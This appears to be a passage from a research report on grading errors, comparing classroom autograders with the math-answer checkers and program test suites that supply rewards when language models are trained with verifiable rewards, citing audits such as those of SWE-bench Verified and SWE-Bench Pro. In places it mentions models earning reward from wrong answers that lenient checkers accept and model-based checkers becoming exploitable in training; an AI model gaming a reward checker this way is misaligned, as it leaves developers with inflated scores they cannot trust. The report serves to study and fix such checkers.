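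| Grading error and setting | Later success after an accurate mark | Later success after the wrong mark | Odds ratio (94% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, interview | 40.3% | 28.8% | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.74) |
| False positive, survey | 37.2% | 16.3% | 0.36 (0.23 to 0.48) |
| False negative, interview | 67.1% | 61.7% | 1.01 (0.67 to 1.37) |
| False negative, survey | 67.0% | 36.3% | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.41) |

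False positives did harm in both settings. When the grader accepted a wrong answer, students spent less time on the model answers and were less willing to recognise their mistake even after reading them. In the survey, the chance that students recognised a wrong answer as wrong fell from 75% to 20% when the grader accepted it. Of the 91 failures that followed a false positive, 55 repeated the original mistake or added new ones. For false negatives in interviews, the percentages imply an odds ratio of about 0.8 rather than 1.01, but both values are inside the interval, which includes no effect.

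In the survey, false negatives reduced later success at least as much as false positives did. Li and colleagues still advise teachers to reduce false positives first, because the two errors caused different kinds of harm. Of the 23 later failures that followed a false negative, 22 came from students who understood the code. Often the student had reworded the answer and made it too vague to count as correct. After a false negative, one student concluded that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, although the course required answers to specify the input. The student then left it out of the next answer and got it wrong.

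This is direct but thin evidence that rejecting a correct answer can make a later answer worse without harming the understanding behind it. The survey contained only 19 false negatives, and the interviews, which contained 37, showed no reliable effect. Li and colleagues suggest that explaining their answers to an interviewer protected students, but they did not test this separately.

Younger students working on longer texts also reacted more to false negatives. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied eighth-grade pupils who wrote essays about the physics of roller coasters. A program called PyrEval checked each essay for six ideas and reported the missing ones to the pupil. In 360 checks on a sample of 60 pupils, it made 91 errors, crediting an absent idea 67 times and missing a present one 24 times.

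The pupils knew that the feedback might be wrong, but they still revised the idea in question after 22 of the 24 false negatives. They did so after only 15 of the 67 false positives. Dey and colleagues found no significant link between leaving false positives uncorrected and scores on a physics test, but only 34 pupils had complete data for that comparison. The study therefore provides stronger evidence about revision than about learning.

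### How far the comparison with models goes

Students and models that are graded repeatedly can both come to favour whatever the grader accepts. The Illinois students copied phrases from accepted answers. In GRPO, wording that regularly accompanies reward becomes more probable, even if it has nothing to do with correctness. Grading errors that depend on features of the response can therefore shape how both students and models answer. Like autograders in education, the checkers that supply rewards can reject answers over notation and use tests that are too particular or check too little.

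Repeated attempts also give a grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. Allowing three attempts more than doubled the rate at which Azad and colleagues' grader gave credit to students without a correct answer. A training system may draw 16 responses to each problem. If all 16 are wrong and the checker has an independent 2% chance of accepting each one, there is a 28% chance that it will accept at least one. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give the only correct response in the group.

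The comparison is weaker where students can draw on something besides the mark. They can read the sample answer, ask the instructor or decide that the grader is wrong. These options don't always protect them, as the pupils' revisions show, but they give students a chance to keep a correct answer that the grader rejected. In basic RLVR, the update uses no feedback except the reward. A model might write in its response that the checker will probably reject a correct answer, but if the checker does, the negative advantage applies to the whole response, including that remark.

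Students also act on their beliefs about the grader, which may be far from the truth. The students thought it rejected almost half of all correct answers, and one kept writing long answers that tended to score badly. A training algorithm responds to the rewards directly, so if long answers earn less reward than short ones on the same problems, the updates favour short ones. Training can also pick up a regularity in the checker that no student would notice, if it affects the rewards often enough.

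An error tied to a particular problem, such as a faulty answer key, can affect a student and a model differently. A student who is marked wrong because of a faulty key may spend an hour looking for a mistake that isn't there, or abandon a sound method. If the key makes a checker reject all of a model's responses, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. The error does more damage if the key matches a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, because the responses with that answer are then the only ones in the group to receive a positive advantage.

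## Errors in checkers of mathematical answers

Checkers of mathematical answers can fail at every stage, from extracting the answer to comparing it with the reference answer. Most of these failures resemble those of autograders in education.

An extraction error can decide the grade, because the later stages work only with the text that the checker extracted. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. The checker then has to parse the answer, or turn typed symbols into a mathematical expression. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual inspection of several rule-based checkers, which found that one dropped the exponent when it parsed a². The report adds that parsing can also alter the reference answer. A checker that drops the exponent from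 both answers can accept a wrong power of a, while one that drops it only from the response rejects a correct a².

The table is ordered by the stages an answer passes through. All the examples except the exponent come from audits by Xin, Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.

| Stage | Reference answer | Response | What can happen | Similar failure in an autograder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 3/4 | "The answer is 3/4" | The checker rejects it | WebAssign rejects an ordered pair with extra parentheses |
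| Parsing | a² | a³ | The checker drops both exponents and accepts it | WebAssign cannot read 3(14) as 3*14 |
| Normalisation | 1/2 | 1/2 followed by a full stop | The checker rejects it | WebAssign rejects 5,000 for 5000 |
| Normalisation | "Any odd number of participants" | "odd" | The checker rejects it | WebAssign rejects "does not exist" for "DNE" |
| Numeric comparison | 10,000 | 10,001 | The checker accepts it | STACK's default tolerance accepts an area calculated with 3 for π |
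| Symbolic comparison | The number of ways to choose 4 of n points, written as a binomial coefficient | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | The checker rejects it | STACK cannot show that Cardano's expression equals 2 |
| Any stage | 1/3 | 12/36 | The checker crashes and gives no verdict | A server restart leaves a submission ungraded |

### An audit with rewritten reference answers

Hugging Face had reported that one evaluation system accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to problems parsing LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. To find which kinds of answer cause such failures, Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. Xin created 2,000 of these because sets and intervals appear in only 0.1% of the answers in existing collections. A program then rewrote the answers in 43 ways. Most of the rewrites preserved an answer's value,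 but others, such as adding 1, deliberately made it wrong.

Xin ran the rewrites through four checker configurations and collected 307,420 verdicts. One configuration, adapted from the code for *DeepSeekMath*, cleans up both answers and compares them as strings. Another is a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then a symbolic one. The other two use the Math-Verify library, one with the default setting, which looks for LaTeX, and one with a setting that looks for plain expressions.

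The third column below gives Xin's main result, which covers only the rewrites within each configuration's contract. These sets differ in size, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The last column adds the other value-preserving rewrites from Xin's supplementary results, so all four percentages cover the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Configuration | Rewrites within its contract | Share of these accepted | Share of all 31,266 accepted |
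|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

The string comparison loses its lead because it isn't designed to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every rewrite that used them. The gap between the two Math-Verify settings widens, and they gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. A paper that names the library but not the setting therefore omits a detail that can substantially change its results.

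Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. The checker accepted 1/2 but rejected 1/2 followed by a full stop or a new line. Xin concludes that most of the problem lies in tidying text rather than parsing mathematical notation, which would make it easy to fix.

However, that share partly reflects how many rewrites of each kind Xin made. Half of the 31,266 rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these. It rejected nearly the same proportion of the rewritten sets and intervals, 37.5%, but there were only 634 of them, so they account for 3.8% of the errors. Sets and intervals probably deserve a small weight because they are rare in the collections. But Xin offers no similar evidence that models often add a full stop to their answers, and a full stop after the answer box does no harm if the checker reads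 only the contents of the box.

The other configurations made different errors. The string comparison rejected a quarter of the rewrites that swapped a fraction for a decimal or the reverse. The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could process, but it crashed on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every unreduced fraction and every set. Xin rightly separates crashes from rejections, because they need different fixes. The cascade and the string comparison agreed on 99.6% of the rewrites that the cascade could process.

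### When a tolerance accepts a wrong whole number

The cascade's numeric stage produced the audit's clearest false positive. It accepts an answer when

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

A relative tolerance of 0.01% is sensible for a rounded decimal, but it can let wrong answers pass when the reference answer is a large whole number, because the permitted difference grows with the size of that answer.

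The answer to "How many whole numbers are there from 0 to 100, including both ends?" is 101. A model that subtracts 0 from 100 and forgets to add 1 will answer 100. The relative difference is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is far above the limit of 0.0001, so the cascade rejects the answer. If the range is 0 to 10,000, the correct answer is 10,001 and the same mistake gives 10,000. The relative difference is then 1/10,001, just under the limit, so the cascade accepts the wrong answer. If the reference answer is 1,000,000, the cascade accepts any whole number within 100 of it.

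Xin tested 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The cascade rejected all those with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted the other 206. Its overall false positive rate was therefore 16.0%, but the rate on a given set of problems depends on how large the answers are. It would be zero on the AIME, where every answer is below 1,000, and could be 100% on a set of counting problems with large answers.

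Xin's other three configurations rejected every answer that was off by one. A developer could fix the cascade by requiring an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number and the question doesn't allow rounding.

This error is mostly problem-linked because it depends on the size of the reference answer, which the model cannot choose. But it could still reward a faulty method, since a model that always fails to add 1 when it should would earn full marks whenever the reference answer was large enough.

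### What checkers reject in real responses

Xin's rewrites are artificial and don't show how often models write answers in these forms. A model that rarely uses the forms that checkers wrongly reject would have correct answers rejected less often than the audit suggests. The measured rates are therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the rate for real responses, although Xin describes them as one.

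Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fairly small reasoning model, to answer the problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a large training collection. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in RLVR systems, and kept those that contained an answer box but failed the check.

Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then reassessed the 226,000 rejected responses, and the 87,000 false negatives are those that both models judged correct. Of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected response, 40,000 had at least one correct response rejected. The share of rejected responses that were correct was highest in a collection of Chinese school problems, at more than half.

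The researchers tested the labels by reading 200 of the supposed false negatives, and disagreed with only one. This is good evidence that the 87,000 were nearly all correct by the researchers' standard. The whole sample came from answers that both models had approved, so it provides little information about correct answers that the two models missed. Requiring both to agree probably made the count too low rather than too high.

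However, their standard was looser than mathematical equality. Their list of causes includes the rounded answers 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which are correct only if the question allowed rounding.

Grok-3-mini also sorted the affected problems by cause. Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. The table gives an example of each main cause.

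| Cause | Reference answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1, 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 |
| Form of a number | 10³ | 1000 |
| Order in a set or list | (6, 3), (9, 3), (9, 5), (54, 5) | (9, 3), (6, 3), (54, 5), (9, 5) |
| Choice of symbols | πk | nπ |

Whether a model can learn to avoid these rejections depends on how consistent the form of the reference answers is. If most of them give ranges as intervals, a model that writes k < −5 will keep losing reward and training can push it towards (−∞, −5), so the error is response-linked. A model could in principle match the reference answer "any odd number of participants", but no general writing habit would lead it to those exact words. That error therefore works much more like a problem-linked one, even though its immediate cause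 is wording.

### Why stronger models lose more correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured the recall and precision of rule-based checkers on several models' answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training datasets. The table gives the recall of three checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of those models. The last column comes from a separate test on a general science dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

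| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues highlight an average recall of 86% for the VERL checker, which mainly matches strings and doesn't interpret LaTeX. The two checkers that do interpret LaTeX average 92% and 93%, so they reject about half as many correct answers. They still reject more than one in ten correct answers on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the mathematical collections, and around half of correct answers on general science.

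Precision was about 99% or higher for all three checkers on the mathematical collections, so when a rule-based checker accepts an answer, the answer usually does match the reference. This is compatible with Xin's off-by-one result, because a checker can be reliable on the mistakes that models usually make and still accept every wrong answer of one unusual kind.

Recall also fell as the models became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules often fail to match. In one problem, the task is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is a binomial coefficient, and the rules rejected a correct response that wrote it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

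A checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, can fall as a model improves, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of correct answers to easy problems and 80% of correct answers to hard ones. If a weak model solves 60 easy problems and no hard ones, recall on its work is 98%. If a stronger model solves the same 60 and another 30 hard ones, the checker accepts about 59 of the easy answers and 24 of the hard ones, so recall falls to 92%. Most of the missing rewards are for hard problems, where the stronger model still has the most to learn.

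### Language models as checkers

One remedy is to let a language model decide whether a response's answer matches the reference answer. Such a model-based checker is often given the question too. Some checkers output only a verdict, and others write their reasoning first. They can handle cases for which nobody has written a rule. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model converted 45° to radians and correctly matched it with π/4.

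The flexibility of language-model checkers brings new mistakes. On Skywork-OR1, a small general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted only 72% of the correct answers when used alone, compared with 88% for the rule-based Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues observe that small models can overthink simple cases. They therefore built hybrid checkers, in which the rules run first and the language model reassesses only the answers the rules reject. A hybrid accepts everything the rules accept, so it cannot have lower recall than the rules alone or accept fewer wrong answers.

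The next table converts their precision and recall figures for Skywork-OR1 into approximate counts. For every 1,000 correct responses, it shows how many each checker accepts and how many wrong responses it also accepts.

| Checker | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 877 | 11 |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 903 | 44 |
| With the same model after training as a checker | 933 | 40 |
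| With xVerify-3B | 958 | 11 |
| With general-verifier | 976 | 20 |

Adding the untrained 1.5B model recovers 26 correct responses but also admits 33 more wrong ones. The specialised checkers do much better. General-verifier recovers 99 correct responses and admits about 9 more wrong ones, while xVerify-3B recovers 81 with almost no increase in wrong ones. These counts come from a fixed set of responses, so they don't show whether a checker stays accurate when a model trains against it. Huang and colleagues found that some model-based checkers with good scores became exploitable in training.

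Another comparison was much less favourable to a language model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a checker as a source of rewards with separate false negative and false positive rates. Gupta and Joshi give their measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

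At those rates, given 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, the rules would accept 448 correct answers and no wrong ones. The language model would accept 419 correct answers and 168 wrong ones, so 29% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. A hybrid that used the language model only to reassess answers rejected by the rules would accept about 492 correct answers, if the two checkers' errors were independent. It would still accept all 168 wrong ones, because the rules reject every wrong answer and so pass all of them to the language model.

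Model-based checkers also differ in how strict they are, which a single accuracy figure may not show. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the responses, and human experts decided which were correct. The results don't include a rule-based checker. In one setting, each checker read the whole response and had to give its verdict within eight tokens.

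On mathematics responses, xVerify-8B, a specialised checker, was correct in 81.6% of its judgements, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 78.2%. Most of xVerify-8B's errors were rejections of correct responses, while most of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's were acceptances of wrong ones. xVerify-8B accepted only 56% of the correct responses, compared with 92% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The published percentages imply that about 360 of the roughly 1,000 responses were correct, which would mean that xVerify-8B accepted about 4% of the wrong responses and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 30%.

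The balance between false positives and false negatives can also shift when only the settings change. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could output up to about 4,000 tokens, it accepted just 48% of the correct mathematics responses and about 5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy barely changed, at 77.9%, so comparing accuracy alone would miss that its errors had shifted from mostly false positives to mostly false negatives.

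General models are not always more lenient than specialised ones. In the setting with longer output, the general model Qwen3-14B had the best accuracy in mathematics, at 85.4%, and accepted 80% of the correct responses. The specialised General-verifier accepted 88% of the correct responses but was only 68.8% accurate. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong responses in that test were deliberately corrupted solutions rather than natural mistakes.

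Grading is harder without a reference answer, because the checker has to assess the solution itself. Gupta and Joshi describe one such checker that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger.

Even large recent models have difficulty judging proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a test in which models judge whether proofs written by other models are valid. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. When the benchmark also assessed the models' explanations, the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 handled correctly fell to 55.1%. These rates don't apply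 to final answers, where a checker can compare a short expression with a reference, but they matter for any attempt to reward valid reasoning as well as correct answers.

### Why the published rates differ

Published estimates of how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers range from about 5% to 65%. The estimates differ mostly because they use different denominators and take answers from different sources.

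| Source | Reported rate | What it is a percentage of | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin | 5% to 46% not accepted | Rewrites within each checker's contract | Artificial changes to reference answers |
| Xu and colleagues | 38.5% correct | Responses that the checker rejected | A 7B model on a large mixed collection |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | 7% to 14% rejected | Correct responses | A 32B model on four training collections |
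| Huang and colleagues, general science | 42% to 65% rejected | Correct responses | The same 32B model on a broader collection |
| Cai and colleagues | 10.4% rejected | Correct answers | MATH-500 |

The counts of Xu and colleagues imply that the checker rejected roughly 10% of correct responses. This is close to the 10.4% on MATH-500 and within the range that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics. The three teams found similar rates even though they used different models, problems and ways of labelling answers. A reasonable estimate is that the rule-based checkers they tested reject about one correct answer in ten on ordinary mathematical training data. The best of these checkers rejected somewhat fewer, and the rate is higher on harder or wordier problems.

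Results for model-based checkers can depend more on the test data than on the checker. In tests by Huang and colleagues, xVerify-3B used alone accepted 99% of correct responses on MATH and 93% on Skywork-OR1. In *VerifyBench*, Li and colleagues found that it accepted 57% of correct mathematics responses. The *VerifyBench* questions were harder and had more open-ended answers, human experts rather than GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the checker received whole responses rather than extracted answers. The two studies don't separate the effects of these differences.

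Even an accurate average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of checker failures across groups of eight responses to the same problem. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, where 0 means failures are no more alike within a problem than between problems and 1 means they are identical within each problem. Shared difficulty may explain part of this. If a checker rejected 10% of correct answers at random, it would usually reject at most one response in a group of eight correct ones. If the same 10% came from problems with awkward reference answers, it would reject none in most groups and all eight in a few.

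## Errors in tests of computer programs

Rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but program tests often accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. They miss bugs that appear only on untested inputs, and they can require details of the test author's solution that the task didn't specify.

### One function and four test suites

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a whole number from 4 to 100 that isn't prime and returns two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. For 12, the pair 2 and 6 is correct, and so is 3 and 4. Three programs attempt the task:

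- Program A tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a divisor. For 12 it returns 2 and 6.
- Program B starts at the square root and counts down. For 12 it returns 3 and 4.
- Program C always returns 2 and half the number, rounded down. For 12 it returns 2 and 6, but for 9 it returns 2 and 4, whose product is 8.

A and B are correct and C is wrong. The table shows how four test suites would grade them if A were the reference solution.

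| Test suite | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin: tries 12 and checks the product | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Thin and over-specific: tries 12 and requires 2 and 6 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Over-specific: tries every input and requires A's output | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Complete: tries every input and checks that both numbers are above 1 and have the right product | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

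The second suite rejects B, which is correct, and accepts C, which is wrong. Fixing both errors requires trying more inputs to expose C and checking the product, instead of comparing with A's output, to accept B.

A complete suite is possible here only because there are just 74 inputs.

Tests in classroom autograders have been both too thin and too specific. The instructor's tests for reversing digits let wrong programs pass, and some student tests rejected correct search trees for putting duplicates in a different place. In training, both kinds of error depend mainly on the problem. Program C, which is wrong for odd numbers, is rewarded however the model writes it, as long as the tests include no odd numbers. Program B could earn the reward by returning the same pair as program A, but the model cannot see which pair the tests expect, and the next problem's tests may require some other detail.

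### Wrong programs that tests accept

In 2023 the EvalPlus project released a version of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with about 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The project also found that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, so tests that copy their expected outputs from reference solutions can be wrong too.

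EvalPlus also extended MBPP, another set of Python problems, to create MBPP+, which has about 105 tests per problem instead of about three. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the two suites to find out what kinds of programs a small number of tests rewards during RLVR. Zhang trained a small model on 250 problems with the original tests as the reward, then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests.

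Not all of these programs were wrong, because the extra tests had faults of their own. An early check by hand covered 24 programs, and Zhang had to discard it when 8 of the verdicts turned out to depend on properties of the tests. The full audit therefore used written rules to separate wrong programs from four other cases:

- The extra tests rejected correct code.
- A test used an input that the problem didn't allow.
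- The program and the tests followed different conventions.
- The program hit a time or memory limit.

Under the first set of rules, 68.84% of the 2,821 programs were truly wrong. As Zhang found more faults in the rules and corrected them, the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. Each correction could only remove programs from the wrong count, so another round might lower the share again. The final figure also has a wide interval, 36.4% to 60.5%, because programs for the same problem tend to get the same verdict. For two other small models the shares were 45% and 63%, although Zhang audited the second less thoroughly.

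The share of wrong programs was much higher, at 81%, when averaged by problem. The acceptable programs therefore came disproportionately from a few problems, where one faulty extra test could reject hundreds of them. Counting failures on a stricter test suite can seriously overstate how many wrong programs the original suite accepts.

The suspect rewards were also concentrated. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and noted where some passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those problems, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. This is what one would expect of a problem-linked error. (Zhang also compared training on the two suites and found little difference in accuracy on new problems.)

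Larger programming tasks often come from real software projects. SWE-bench, the best-known set, gives a model a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or request filed on GitHub. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the checker runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness in 2024.

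In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 of these tasks. The tests for 22.4% of them accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference patch. This figure rose to 57.8% when a stronger language model wrote the candidate patches, so it depends on the patch writer as well as the tests.

The 22% and 58% figures are shares of tasks in which at least one patch differs from the reference, not shares of accepted patches that are wrong. A differing patch can still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the shares to 8.2% and 21.8%. An earlier version of the paper gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% because it included three tasks whose only passing patches matched the real fix.

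For training, the share of rewarded solutions that are wrong is more informative. Rajan measured this share in a sample of 873 solutions from SWE-smith, a public training set whose solutions had all passed their tests. None of the sampled solutions was identical to the reference.

| What the check found | Share of the 873 accepted solutions |
|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
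| Behaved differently on an input that the issue describes | 19.4% |
| Wrong, according to a language model's review | 6.9% |

Most differences in the second row were harmless, such as the order of items in an output. In 15 cases the solution followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The share of wrong solutions ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on which reviews are counted, and was 5.4% in a second training set, R2E-Gym. No person labelled these cases. If the reviews are roughly right, the tests' precision was about 90% to 95% on ordinary solutions, compared with about 99% for rule-based checkers on mathematics.

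### Correct programs that tests reject

The clearest evidence of false negatives comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for review because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138.

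The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model tended to fail. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so even if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective despite the earlier screening.

The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, the notes in Python code that show what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that calls its function something else fails with an import error.

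In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task came from a change that fixed three separate issues in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. Because the description covers only one of the issues the tests check, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Remembering a project's history can help a model pass such tests. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced this parameter in a particular release. A programmer who didn't know this could write a sound fix and still fail. Used as a training reward, the test would favour solutions that draw on knowledge of the project's history over equally valid ones that don't.

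OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. It explains that developers write the tests in a code contribution to check that specific change and have no reason to make them fair to every other solution.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

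| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct work |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct work |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct work |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Accepts incomplete work |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task too easy |
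| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But many of the repairs were precautionary, such as narrowing a grading script to run fewer irrelevant tests. The audits for actual mismatches flagged 200 tasks, or 27%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

One unstated requirement was to remove the ".app" ending from an application's name, as the reference patch did. The instructions told the model to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so two of the four model setups reported "Sample.app" where the test required "Sample". The engineers repaired the task by stating the rule in the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to use the new instructions to write a solution that passed the tests.

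Such a repair turns a hidden preference into a stated requirement, so rejecting "Sample.app" is no longer an error. It doesn't work when a test depends on how the reference patch is written, because stating the requirement would reveal the solution. Dan and colleagues removed tasks with such tests.

Tests in training data can also reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set. Two language models looked for test requirements that might reject a correct patch. For each requirement, they wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed in that detail, then ran the tests on it. If the tests failed, the patch was a concrete example of the suspected error, though a model still judged whether it was a reasonable solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts to repair a task produced one that passed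 a second audit without giving away the solution.

Replacing or adding tests can introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write tests to catch wrong patches that existing tests had accepted. Of the 105 new tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. These tests had bugs such as a wrong import path or a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding them to a training suite unchecked would replace false positives with false negatives.

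This figure measures something different from the classroom result, which looks much better, with GPT-4's test suites accepting 92.8% of correct student programs. The classroom problems were also far smaller, and those suites took their expected outputs from the reference solution, so it was very unlikely to fail them. Running every new test on the reference patch would have caught Rajan's 65 failures, but it cannot catch an over-specific test. All four suites in the factor example accept program A.

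### Several correct outputs, and correct output in the wrong layout

Contest problems often accept any of several valid outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system that writes programs for contests, reports that about a quarter of its validation problems were of this kind. The researchers compared each program's output with the one that most human solutions gave, so a correct program with a different valid output could fail. They also tried accepting any output that a human solution had produced, which reduced false negatives but significantly increased false positives.

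A more direct remedy is to write a small checking program for each problem, like the one that multiplies the two factors. *CodeContests-O* (2026) found that such programs raised the share of correct solutions accepted but slightly lowered the share of wrong ones rejected. Both shares therefore need to be measured, since a test suite that rejected everything would score perfectly on incorrect submissions alone. *CodeContests+* (2025) measured both on 10,166 problems, using at least 10 correct and 10 incorrect submissions for each.

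A program can find the right data but print it in the wrong layout. Some contest systems have a separate verdict for this, "presentation error". The help page *PE* on the teaching site Jutge describes such a program as almost correct and advises the student to check for blank lines, spaces and capital letters.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) publishes a standard list of verdicts for contest software in its *JSON Format*. The list includes two versions of the presentation error. One counts as solving the problem, and the other becomes "wrong answer" on systems that don't support it. The list also has a verdict for programs that print the correct output but are too slow, and another for a failure of the judging system.

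The ICPC finals use fewer categories. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), "wrong answer" covers both incorrect output and output in the wrong format. The judges reduce the harm by ignoring differences in the amount of whitespace, unless the problem statement specifies otherwise. They still reject output with misspellings, wrong capitalization or leftover debugging messages. These rules are public, so contestants can follow them.

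A reward of 1 or 0 resembles the judging at the ICPC finals, but often without published rules. A training system could log presentation errors separately, even if it gave them no reward. Developers would then know whether a score rose because of better algorithms or better output formatting.

### Timeouts, crashes and flaky tests

Some correct programs fail for reasons unrelated to their output. A reasonable time limit is fair when the task demands speed, but a slow test server or irrelevant tests can also use up the time. Dan and colleagues found that some graders ran the tests for an entire software project when only a few were relevant. Limiting the test runs for 253 tasks to the relevant parts removed timeouts and out-of-memory failures. Another tool started up to 128 parallel processes to run a small test file, then crashed and reported that no tests had run.

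Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on identical code, are more likely to make a correct patch fail when it must pass many of them. Dan and colleagues removed 16 tasks whose grading lists named a whole test file, which meant that an unrelated failure anywhere in the file would cause a correct patch to be rejected. If a file contains 50 flaky tests and each fails by chance once in 200 runs, a correct patch will fail at least one of them 22% of the time.

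A flaky test failure, like a server failure, is usually close to a random error, and running the tests again may reverse it. An error caused by a missing component is tied to the specific problem. In one task, the software environment lacked a program that a test needed. The test system skipped the test and the grader counted this as a failure, so every patch for that task failed.

### Formal proofs

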